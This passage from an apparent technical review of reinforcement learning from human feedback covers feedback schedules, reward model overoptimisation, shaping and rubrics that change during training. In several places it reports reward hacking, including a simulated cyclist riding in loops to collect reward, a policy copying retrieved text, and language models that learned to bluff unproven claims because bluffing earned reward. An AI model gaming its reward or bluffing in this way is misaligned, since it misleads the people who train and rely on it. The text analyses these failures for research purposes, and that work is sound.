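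The Minecraft experiments have a similar problem with assigning credit over time. Arumugam and colleagues warn that feedback can affect stored actions the trainer didn't mean to judge. In Deep TAMER, credit from successive pieces of feedback overlapped across left and right turns, and the learner sometimes got stuck alternating between them. A person who heard "good" after turning left would rarely conclude that the praise also applied to the right turn before it.

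A network can also lose one behaviour while learning another, because the same weights produce both. Suppose a robot's preference for stopping is one weight times the amount of pink it sees, which is 1 for a ball and 0.5 for a poster. Teaching the robot not to stop at the poster lowers the weight, which also makes it less likely to stop at the ball. A learner with separate entries for the ball and the poster wouldn't have this problem, but it couldn't apply a lesson about one object to another.

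Both Minecraft learners forgot behavior they had already learned. Near the end of training, Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle of the room instead of following the walls, though it nearly always recovered after a few more updates. Some Deep TAMER runs never recovered. Arumugam and colleagues reduced the risk of forgetting by freezing the part of the network that processes images. People forget too, but someone who learns a new rule can usually still state the old one.

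### Learning from written explanations

A written explanation can supply much of what a score leaves out. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied this with 104 pairs of people. In each of ten rounds, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. The other player, who could see what each shape was worth, then wrote a message.

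Most rounds (63%) included praise or criticism, such as "good job". In 34% the teacher described the task, for example by saying that light-blue squares were valuable, and in 6% the teacher said what the learner should have done. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to simple praise or criticism as the learner improved, but they went back to describing when learners did badly on the sixth round. They evidently used praise and criticism for a different purpose than explanations, and explained most when the learner was struggling to understand.

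The researchers then built programs that infer the value of each kind of shape from the messages. They treated the sentiment of a message as the sum of the values of the shapes it refers to, plus noise. Suppose the robot has collected a blue square and a yellow circle, and the program starts with no information about either. If "good job" has a sentiment of 10, the best guess is 5 for each shape. If the teacher instead writes that blue squares are good, with the same sentiment, the program assigns all 10 to the square and learns nothing about the circle, because the message names only the square.

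Sumers and colleagues repeated the experiment with human teachers and three artificial learners. All three learned from the messages. The best learner, which included extra assumptions about what people imply when they write, came close to human performance. The human learners had the advantage of also seeing their scores.

The best of these programs was a small purpose-built model rather than a modern language model, so the experiment mainly shows how much information people put into written feedback. Today's language models need far less special preparation to use that information. If a user tells a chatbot that it gave the wrong dose and asks for a new answer, the model can use the correction immediately, without a gradient update. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiments give some quantitative evidence of this ability, since policies did better when the language model judging them had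 written criteria to apply.

That judge applied an explanation to another model's work, which is easier than learning a lasting lesson from the explanation. Language models also misread written criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge did. Training on explanations doesn't always help, as Wang and colleagues found with written justifications.

A correction in a conversation normally affects the model only while the text is in its context. To make the effect last, a developer can have the model revise its answer and then train on the revision. But if the developer first converts the revision into a score or preference, the explanation in the correction is lost, and the gradient update reinforces everything in the revised answer.

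## Deciding how much feedback to collect and when

A rating or comparison describes the answers that a rater saw, but training soon changes the answers the policy produces. A team therefore has to decide how many judgements to collect and how to spread them over the training run.

### Why timing matters

Suppose a policy's first answers run from 50 to 150 words, and raters prefer the longer ones because they contain more of what the user needs. A simple reward model might learn to add 1 point for every 50 words, which ranks those answers well. Reinforcement learning then favours longer answers, and by week five the policy writes 600 words. The reward model scores such an answer 10 points above one of 100 words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, practically every rater would then prefer the longer answer, although no rater has compared such a pair.

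*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) attributes such errors to the gap between the policy's new outputs and the data the reward model learned from. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, which researchers call overoptimisation. Training against a fixed reward model nearly always raises its scores, but quality as people would judge it improves only for a while and then often declines.

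New judgements can correct an out-of-date reward model, but early judgements influence which outputs later raters see. Suppose the early policy's short answers are usually wrong, raters mark them down, and training cuts their share of outputs from 50% to 1%. Only about 2 in every 100 pairs will then contain a short answer, so later raters will have little chance to mark short answers up, even if the policy can now write good ones. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the first comparisons for 200 passes before the policy started learning, to make it less likely that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

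### Three query schedules

A uniform schedule asks for the same number of judgements in every session. A decaying schedule starts with large sessions and shrinks them, and an increasing schedule does the opposite. If $t$ is the number of training steps so far and $T$ is a constant that controls how fast the sessions change, the usual formulas are

$$n_{\text{decay}} \propto \frac{T}{T + t}, \qquad n_{\text{increase}} \propto \frac{T + t}{T}.$$

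The table shows 1,000 judgements divided among ten evenly spaced sessions. For each formula, $T$ is set so that the first session is twice or half the uniform size.

| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decaying | 200 | 153 | 125 | 105 | 90 | 80 | 71 | 64 | 58 | 54 |
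| Increasing | 50 | 61 | 72 | 83 | 94 | 106 | 117 | 128 | 139 | 150 |

After five sessions, the reward model has 673 judgements to learn from under the decaying schedule, 500 under the uniform one and 360 under the increasing one. The last three sessions, when the policy is closest to its final form, provide 176, 300 and 417 judgements respectively.

Christiano and colleagues' own schedule reduced the query rate more steeply, in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. Each doubling of the training time therefore brought the same number of queries, so there were as many between steps one million and two million as between two million and four million. This makes sense if the policy changes quickly at first and slowly later. If the policy discovers a new strategy late in training, the reward model will need more judgements when few are being collected.

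### A test with simulated teachers

The main experiment on query schedules is now old, and it used small simulated robots. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which a program takes the place of the human teacher. The program has access to the true reward for each task and compares two clips of the robot's behaviour. Because people don't compare clips perfectly, the researchers also gave the program specific faults and habits, one at a time.

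| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks by the Bradley–Terry model, so a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time |
| Mistaken | Reverses the oracle's choice 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |

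The short-sighted teacher gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The equal and skipping teachers use a threshold of one tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip. If that average is 25, the equal teacher declares a tie when the two clips' rewards are within 2.5 of each other, and the skipping teacher discards a pair if both clips earn less than 2.5.

Lee and colleagues trained robots on four tasks. A two-legged robot and a four-legged one had to walk, and a robot arm had to press a button in one task and sweep an object into a hole in another. They trained each robot with two algorithms, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer one called PEBBLE. They ran every combination ten times and compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

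*PEBBLE* (2021) lets the robot explore on its own before collecting any feedback, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. A robot that moves at random produces clips that are hard to compare, so exploring first gives the human or simulated judge more varied and coherent behaviour to compare. PEBBLE also keeps all the robot's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, which requires no new judgements. If a past movement scored 0.2 under the old reward model and scores 0.9 under the new one, the policy learns from the 0.9.

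On three running and walking tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher to match a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. Even with 2,100 comparisons, the older method didn't match its own corresponding algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also acted as teachers themselves and trained new behaviours, such as waving a leg, in an hour or less.

#### What the teachers' faults did

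In B-Pref, PEBBLE beat the older method on most tasks. Both did fairly well with teachers who gave only correct labels, but often did badly with teachers who made mistakes or labeled stochastically. Soft labels of 0.95 barely helped.

The four-legged robot, one of the harder tasks, learned more from the equal and skipping teachers than from the oracle. Lee and colleagues don't test why. The oracle names a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, so one likely reason ties helped is the steadying effect that Liu and colleagues later found they have on reward models for text.

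The skipping result is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues define the teacher as dropping pairs in which both clips are poor, but describe it in their discussion of the results as dropping pairs with similar behaviour. If the definition is correct, the gain would suggest that learning which of two bad movements is slightly less bad can be worse than learning nothing from them.

#### What the schedules did

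Lee and colleagues tested the schedules only with PEBBLE and the oracle. They doubled the size of the first session for the decaying schedule and halved it for the increasing one, keeping the total number of queries the same. Neither schedule produced a large gain in most of the tasks, and they concluded that both were less effective than making the same number of queries in every session. They suggested that a schedule that adapts to the robot's progress might do better.

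Timing may still matter. Doubling or halving the first session is a mild change, and in all three schedules, collection continued until late in training. Christiano and colleagues tested a far more extreme schedule, collecting every comparison at the start, and their policy did poorly. PEBBLE's early exploration may also have made timing matter less in this test, because it makes the first clips more useful than those from a random policy.

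These tests used an oracle instead of people because Lee and colleagues considered human input too slow for a benchmark. The oracle doesn't get tired, learn as it works or find the last session's clips harder to tell apart than the first's. Human teachers often change their feedback over a session, which could favour one schedule over another.

Later researchers have questioned how well such programs stand in for people. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared simulated labels with crowdsourced human labels on standing, walking and running tasks, and found the simulated ones a good substitute only in some circumstances. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add that most earlier work made errors equally likely whatever the teacher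 was looking at. B-Pref's mistaken teacher, for example, is as likely to misjudge an obvious pair as a close one.

### From sessions to weekly batches

Christiano and colleagues trained their policy and reward model at the same time, while raters judged new clips of the policy's behaviour. Teams that train language models have mostly worked in rounds, completing the whole training loop before collecting judgements on the new policy's answers.

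Wolf and colleagues trace this approach to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic team found that its reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers, and attributed this to a lack of such answers in the data. A better policy produces more of them, so each round could add some of the missing data. At the start of every round, the team reset the policy to the same supervised model, trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

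Meta collected data on a larger scale for its Llama 2 chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of over 70,000 a week. Later batches were generally larger. Meta followed this increasing schedule because it added raters and the existing ones became faster, rather than because it had found late judgements more valuable.

As the Llama 2 models improved, the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to raters increasingly having to choose between two good answers. A close pair costs about as much to judge as an obvious one but provides less information about which answer to prefer. A team that buys the same number of comparisons every week may therefore learn less about rankings from each batch.

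A year later, Meta took the answers for some of its comparisons from several models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how this worked for questions about images. The team kept a pool of the best recent models, each with different characteristics, and updated it every week. Raters could also correct mistakes in the answer they preferred.

Commercial contracts limit how closely a team can follow any schedule. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers a batch of data each week for six weeks. The team uses the first weeks to settle the instructions and should expect to discard more of the early data for poor quality. It hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five. Vendors also book raters weeks ahead, so a team that realises in week three that it should wait for a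 better model usually can't postpone the work. That makes the adaptive schedule Lee and colleagues suggested difficult to use with paid raters.

The risk of wasting early judgements is an argument against a strongly decaying schedule. If half the judgements in the first two sessions of the ten-session example are unusable, the decaying schedule loses about 176 of its 1,000 judgements, the uniform one 100 and the increasing one about 56. A small pilot before the first full session would reduce the loss under any of the three schedules.

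Current outputs matter for language models too, but Lambert says this isn't well documented. He cites 2025 work by Malik and colleagues as evidence that preference data from a team's own models trains better policies than popular datasets of other models' answers. In practice, "current" answers often come from the same model family rather than the exact version in training.

### What repeated rounds change

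Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct study of repeated rounds with language models. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in place of a human rater. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those choices and used it to train the policy. They could measure overoptimisation by comparing the small reward model's scores with the large one's, which they treated as the truth.

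They tried three ways of using the comparisons from earlier rounds. In the table, the policy always returns to its supervised starting point before training. The first row shows the result after one round, and the others show the results after four.

| What the reward model learned from | Comparisons | True score after long optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| The first round | 1,000 | Fell below zero |
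| The newest round only | 1,000 | Stayed positive |
| A sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Stayed positive, slightly better overall |
| All four rounds together | 4,000 | Stayed positive, best overall |

The second row is good evidence that newer outputs help, because its reward model had no more comparisons than the first row's, but they covered answers from a later policy. The last row's reward model had both newer comparisons and four times as many, so that row can't separate the two effects. Wolf and colleagues note that earlier work had found less overoptimisation with more data.

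The study doesn't directly show whether several small rounds are better than one large one, because the researchers didn't include a run that collected all 4,000 comparisons on answers from the starting policy. Such a run might also have avoided the collapse.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. When the researchers continued training from the previous round's policy, using a sample of the comparisons, the policy couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When they used the same sampling but restarted from the supervised model each time, the policy improved from round to round. Starting from a blend of old and new policies produced steady gains but didn't correct the runs that had gone most wrong.

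Mistakes can be hard to correct later. A new reward model can score a bad habit correctly, but by then the policy may produce little else, leaving few better answers to reinforce. Going back to an earlier model removes the habit but also loses any useful progress made since.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to reduce retraining by combining the reward models from different rounds instead of pooling their data. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters did no better than using the newest model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one had, by the fourth round, come close to the result from pooling all the data.

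For most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. These results may not hold for larger systems, since the policy was very small even by 2025 standards. The simulated rater also applied the same standard in every round. Pooling human scores from different rounds would be riskier if the standard had changed between them.

### Choosing which outputs to judge

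A team can also get more from the same number of judgements by choosing the pairs carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Lee and colleagues compared this disagreement rule with several others, including an entropy rule, which uses one reward model and picks the pairs for which its prediction is closest to 50%. Suppose three reward models give the first clip in one pair probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being better, and all give 0.5 for another pair. The disagreement rule picks the first pair, because a judgement would show which model is wrong. The entropy rule, if it uses the model that gave 0.5 both times, ranks the pairs equally, although the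 second may just be a tie.

On the four-legged robot, the disagreement and entropy rules both led to better results than random selection. A coverage rule, which picks pairs that are as different as possible from the others in the batch, was no better than random selection and took longer. The disagreement and entropy rules also sent the equal teacher more pairs it called ties, but the robots still learned more. The share of clear winners is therefore a poor measure of how useful a batch is, at least with a teacher who recognises ties correctly.

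People compare clips less reliably when the clips are similar. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that this problem gets worse as a single policy improves, because its clips become more alike. They also criticise PEBBLE for drawing its pairs from old experience, since some judgements then concern behaviour the policy no longer shows. Asking only about current behaviour avoids that but can leave other good strategies unexplored.

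Their solution is to train several policies at once. One maximises only the reward model's score. The others also earn a bonus for behaving in recognisably different ways, but only while their scores stay within a set fraction of the first policy's. The teacher then compares clips from different policies. These clips are current and easier to tell apart.

The results below come from two simple navigation tasks with simulated teachers. Higher scores are better. QPA is an earlier method that collects feedback on the current policy's behaviour, and RUNE is one that encourages exploration where the reward model is uncertain.

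| Task and number of comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Open space, 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| Maze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² had a clear lead in the open space after 4 comparisons, but QPA had overtaken it by 10. In the maze, PB² was last after 8 comparisons and first after 20. The scores also varied widely between runs, so the table gives only moderate support for using several policies. The idea may still suit chatbots, though Driss and colleagues didn't test language models. Meta's pool of different models for Llama 3 would have given its raters more varied pairs in a similar way.

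### One large round or several small ones

Collecting all the feedback in one large round is simpler, because the team writes one set of instructions, books the raters once and retrains the reward model once. This is reasonable if the policy will change only slightly, for example in a short final adjustment to its tone, but riskier if the policy will train for a long time, because nobody will have judged the answers it ends up writing.

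For longer training, the evidence favours collecting feedback in several rounds of roughly equal size after a small pilot. Wolf and colleagues' results also support keeping the old comparisons and restarting the policy from the same point each round. Three rounds would be a sensible first plan, with some of the budget held back in case the reward model is still unreliable.

A team can decide whether to use that reserve by testing the reward model on a few hundred new pairs from the current policy. Suppose the reward model predicts the rater's choice in 74% of held-out pairs from the last batch but only 62% of the new ones. With 400 pairs in each set, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so the drop is probably real.

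The new pairs may be harder, as they were for Llama 2. Having a second rater judge them helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the two raters agree on 64% of the new pairs, a reward model with 62% accuracy predicts a rater's choice about as well as another rater could. If they agree on 75%, the reward model is missing differences that people can see, and the team should collect more judgements on current answers.

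The team also needs to know whether to collect more judgements of any kind or newer ones in particular. It can retrain the reward model on half the existing data, then test this version and the original on the new pairs. If accuracy is 58% with half the data and 62% with all of it, more data of any kind may help. If accuracy is the same for both but rises after the team adds 200 comparisons of current answers, the old data are out of date.

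Raters should also compare the current policy's answers with those from the previous round, without knowing which is which. If the reward model's average score has gone up but raters prefer the older answers, the team should stop training the policy before collecting more feedback. More training against the same reward model would probably make the answers worse, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that the damage could be hard to undo.

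If ties become more common, the team can first try pairing answers from different versions of the model, or choosing prompts on which the reward models disagree. If careful raters still see little difference between the answers, another 10,000 comparisons of the same kind will add little, and the money is better spent on harder prompts or more expert raters.

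## Raising the standard as the model improves

The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to touch a spot in their cage by gradually changing what earned them food. He first fed a bird for turning slightly towards the spot. Once it did that often, he fed it only for moving towards the spot, then for standing closer, then for moving its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. Trainers call this shaping. An untrained pigeon may never touch the spot by chance, so a trainer who waits for it to do so may have nothing to reward.

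A developer can try the same approach with a policy, but a policy doesn't respond to lost rewards as a pigeon does. When familiar behaviour stops earning food, an animal often tries many new things, and the trainer can reward whichever comes closest to the goal. Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers score zero, and it doesn't start experimenting. A strictness schedule therefore has to set the standard so that some of the policy's ordinary answers pass and others fail.

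### How many answers should pass

Suppose a passing answer scores 1, a failing one scores 0, and a share $p$ of answers pass. The variance of the scores, which measures their spread, is $p(1-p)$. The chance that all answers in a group of eight get the same score is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

| Pass rate | Variance | Groups of eight with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
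| 20% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 85% |

A test that nearly every answer passes gives the policy as little to learn from as one that nearly every answer fails.

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 5 and the policy improves over ten weeks. The table shows how many answers would meet each pass mark.

| Lowest score that passes | Week one | Week ten |
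|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |

A pass mark of 2 works well in week one but is nearly useless by week ten, when a pass mark of 4 would be better. The developer could instead skip the pass mark and use the five-point scores as rewards. All eight answers would then get the same score in only 0.4% of groups in week one and 0.07% in week ten. A fixed graded scale can therefore keep separating answers as the policy improves, at least until most answers score 5.

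### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a more general account of why the spread of scores matters. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. A large difference between two answers that the policy almost never produces therefore adds almost nothing to it.

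They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance averaged over the training prompts. Lowering the pass rate from 50% to 2% cuts the variance from 0.25 to about 0.02, which multiplies this minimum time by about 2.3. The slowdown can be larger in practice, because the theorem assumes exact gradients, while a real algorithm has to estimate them from a few answers.

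Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred without separating the answers any better. They trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model in place of human preferences. One of their test reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers very similar scores. The policy improved much more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones that spread the scores more widely.

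After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to have low variance, so they don't mean that accuracy is unimportant. In longer runs with inaccurate reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could fall. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest gain in that model's own scores, but not in true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

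Razin and colleagues also proved that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy being trained. In their proof, each reward model gives a high score to only one answer, so a policy that almost never writes that answer learns slowly from it. This supports changing the standard during training, since the policy's answers change as it trains. However, their experiments compared different starting policies and didn't follow one policy under a changing standard.

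### Which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

When a policy almost never succeeds, developers often reward near misses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this in two tasks. When the model must produce a particular sequence, the reward is higher when fewer edits separate the output from the target. In mathematics, an answer earns credit for each of five key parts of the solution it contains. Rewards like these make learning easier but can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

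Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is a number for each situation $s$, and rewards the change in potential from one situation to the next:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the discount. Over $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

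$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero when the task ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Potential-based shaping would have stopped the virtual dogs from walking up and down to collect praise. Suppose one tile has a potential of 1, the next tile towards the house has a potential of 2, and the discount is 0.9. Stepping towards the house earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. With the second step discounted, the round trip is worth 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19, so the dog gains nothing by pacing.

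Ng and colleagues also proved that added reward must be based on a potential to be safe when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Any other addition can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some task. They traced several known failures to added rewards that weren't based on a potential. In a 1998 case, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever.

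The theorem doesn't cover ordinary partial credit for a chatbot's answer. The whole answer is one step that ends the task, so the final potential is zero and the theorem allows only a bonus that is the same for every answer. A score of 0.67 for two findings out of three varies with the answer, so it can change the best policy.

Suppose the policy can either write a safe summary that always has two of the three findings, or attempt a complete one that's right half the time and worthless otherwise. With pass-or-fail scoring, the safe summary scores 0 and the attempt averages 0.5. With partial credit, the safe summary scores 0.67 and becomes the better choice. If only complete summaries are useful, the developer should withdraw partial credit once the policy can sometimes write them. If a summary with two findings is two thirds as useful as a complete one, partial credit matches the goal and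 can stay.

Agents that work over many steps can use potentials more directly. *Tev* (2026) compared rewarding an agent for changes in its progress score with giving it the current score as a reward at every turn. Suppose an agent with a progress score of 0.8 does nothing useful for ten turns. Without a discount, rewarding changes gives it nothing for those turns, while rewarding the current score gives it 0.8 each turn. In the experiment, rewarding the current score produced longer runs, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted its work. Rewarding changes raised the success rate by 0.04 compared with a single reward at the end.

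A developer doesn't need to withdraw potential-based rewards, because they don't change which policy is best. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner given these rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with higher estimates in situations with higher potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robotics projects have nevertheless used simpler shaping rewards without that guarantee, which doesn't help much if training never finds the best policy.

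### Ways to tighten the standard

The most direct method is to raise the pass mark as results improve. *ExpThink* (2026) does this separately for each problem to shorten a model's reasoning. It records the shortest correct answer the model has found so far and gives the full reward to correct answers close to that length. Longer correct answers earn a partial reward, because on a hard problem they may be the model's only successes.

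For instance, if the shortest correct answer so far has 400 words, one with 450 might earn 1 and one with 900 might earn 0.5. When the model finds a correct answer with 300 words, the target falls. But the target can't rise again, so a lucky 40-word guess could set a length that the model can't reach by reasoning.

A developer can also stop rewarding intermediate achievements, much as Skinner stopped feeding the pigeon for turning. A coding model might earn points at first for code that runs, and later only for code that passes the tests. Withdrawing the first reward shouldn't undo the behaviour it taught if the final goal also requires that behaviour, as passing the tests requires code that runs.

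When Meta left the weaker preferences out of the training data for Llama 3, it set a minimum for the difference between two answers, not for the quality of either one. Fewer pairs pass this kind of filter as a policy improves and its answers become more alike. If 60% of early pairs pass and 30% of late ones do, a batch of 10,000 comparisons yields 6,000 usable pairs early on and 3,000 later. The reward model then gets fewer examples of the small differences that matter most by that stage.

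The standard can also rise automatically if each new answer competes against one from a recent version of the policy. A policy that is only as good as its opponent wins half the time, which gives win-or-lose scores their highest variance. If the policy improves by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, it wins 73% of the time until the developer updates the opponent. But if the policy gets worse, its next opponent will be easier to beat, so the developer also needs a fixed check on quality.

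### Rubrics that change during training

A developer who uses a rubric can change the weights or the criteria themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuCL*, changed the weights while training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. They tested the model on 2,000 examples and sorted six general criteria by how often it met them. Easy criteria included finding the right part of the image, and the two hard ones were coherent reasoning and support from visual evidence. The correct final answer contributed 70% of the reward, and the rubric contributed the rest:

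$$r_{\text{rubric}} = (1 - \lambda)\, r_{\text{easy}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{hard}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ stayed at zero until the average score on the easy criteria had been at least 0.9 for 20 steps in a row. It then rose either in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve that reached its maximum sooner.

| Reward | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.13% |
| Final answer and all criteria, equally weighted | 57.56% |
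| Easy criteria first, straight-line increase | 58.41% |
| Easy criteria first, S-shaped increase | 60.06% |

Both schedules beat fixed equal weights, but the shape of the increase made more difference than having a schedule. About half of the gap between the two schedules came from one counting benchmark. The comparison also has no run that used the final weights from the start, so the gain may come partly from putting more weight on the hard criteria, not from introducing them later.

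Chen and colleagues justify their order by the relative noise in each criterion, $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$, where $p$ is how often the model meets it. This is 7 for a criterion met 2% of the time and 0.14 for one met 98% of the time. The measure always favors training on the easier criterion, even when the model meets it so often that it has very little variance and hardly separates the model's answers. The formula is a good reason to delay criteria the model almost never meets, but it doesn't justify spending long on those it has nearly mastered.

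*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the rubrics during training. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, searches the web and writes research reports. For each prompt, a language model first wrote criteria based on a web search. At every training step, that language model read the policy's latest reports and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded strengths that the existing rubric missed, while others penalised tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word.

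To keep the rubrics short, Shao and colleagues dropped any new criterion that gave every report in a group the same score, then ranked the rest by standard deviation and kept only those with the highest. With pass-or-fail scores, a criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, one that seven meet has 0.33, and one that all eight meet has 0. The rule therefore removes a criterion once the policy has mastered it, so the standard rises without a planned schedule.

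A rule like this could also remove a vital criterion, such as giving the right dose, because every report already meets it. The policy could then stop meeting it without losing reward. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the original search-based criteria throughout training. High variance doesn't show that a criterion is important either, since reports may differ most in a trivial point of style.

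Training without the new criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The benefit is modest and may not all come from stricter grading, because the new criteria also contained information that the policy had found while searching. The method still worked when Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from, to write and apply the criteria instead of stronger models. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the stronger models.

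In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) found new criteria by comparing the policy's current answers with older ones. One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it, but one adds an irrelevant detail about acids. Both get full marks until someone adds a criterion that separates them.

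For each prompt, a language model compared eight pairs of answers and added about eight criteria to a human-written rubric. Each pair had one answer from the current policy and one from either the original model or the policy at the previous step. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on general questions. The second column is the model's score on other human-written rubrics.

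| Criteria used in training | Human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed, written by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Fixed, plus new ones from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Fixed, plus new ones from comparison with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
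| Fixed, plus new ones from comparison with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Adding criteria drawn from comparisons improved results on every measure. The gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from about 8 points to about 3 after correcting for length, so part of it probably reflects longer answers. On the human rubrics, criteria from single answers did about as well as those from comparisons. Taking the older answer in each pair from the previous step instead of the original model also made little difference, so there's no clear evidence that the older answer has to be recent.

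Rezaei and colleagues also proved that missing criteria can distort the policy's gradient by at most an amount proportional to their total weight. Adding correct criteria lowers this limit. The proof doesn't cover criteria that a language model has misjudged or invented.

### Starting generously

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the closest test of starting generously and then cutting back. Its models had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. When it doesn't, the honest answer is to state this and list everything that does follow, which a program can check. A model can also bluff by claiming that the conclusion follows without giving a proof. The researchers deliberately rewarded this bluff, as a real reward function might when no program can check a claim.

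If a bluff earns a reward of $b$, a correct honest answer earns $r$, and honest attempts are correct with probability $p$, then honesty has the higher expected reward when $pr > b$. The researchers set $r$ at 1.39 times $b$. Their starting model got 66% of its honest attempts right, so the expected reward for an honest attempt was only 0.92 times the reward for a bluff.

They trained three runs at this ratio from the start. The share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15% before rising to between 20% and 47% by the end. They also trained the same starting model for 200 steps with a reward only for answers with valid evidence. This raised its success rate to 77%, which made an honest attempt worth 1.07 times a bluff at the original ratio. They then trained this model at that ratio in three runs, which stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%.

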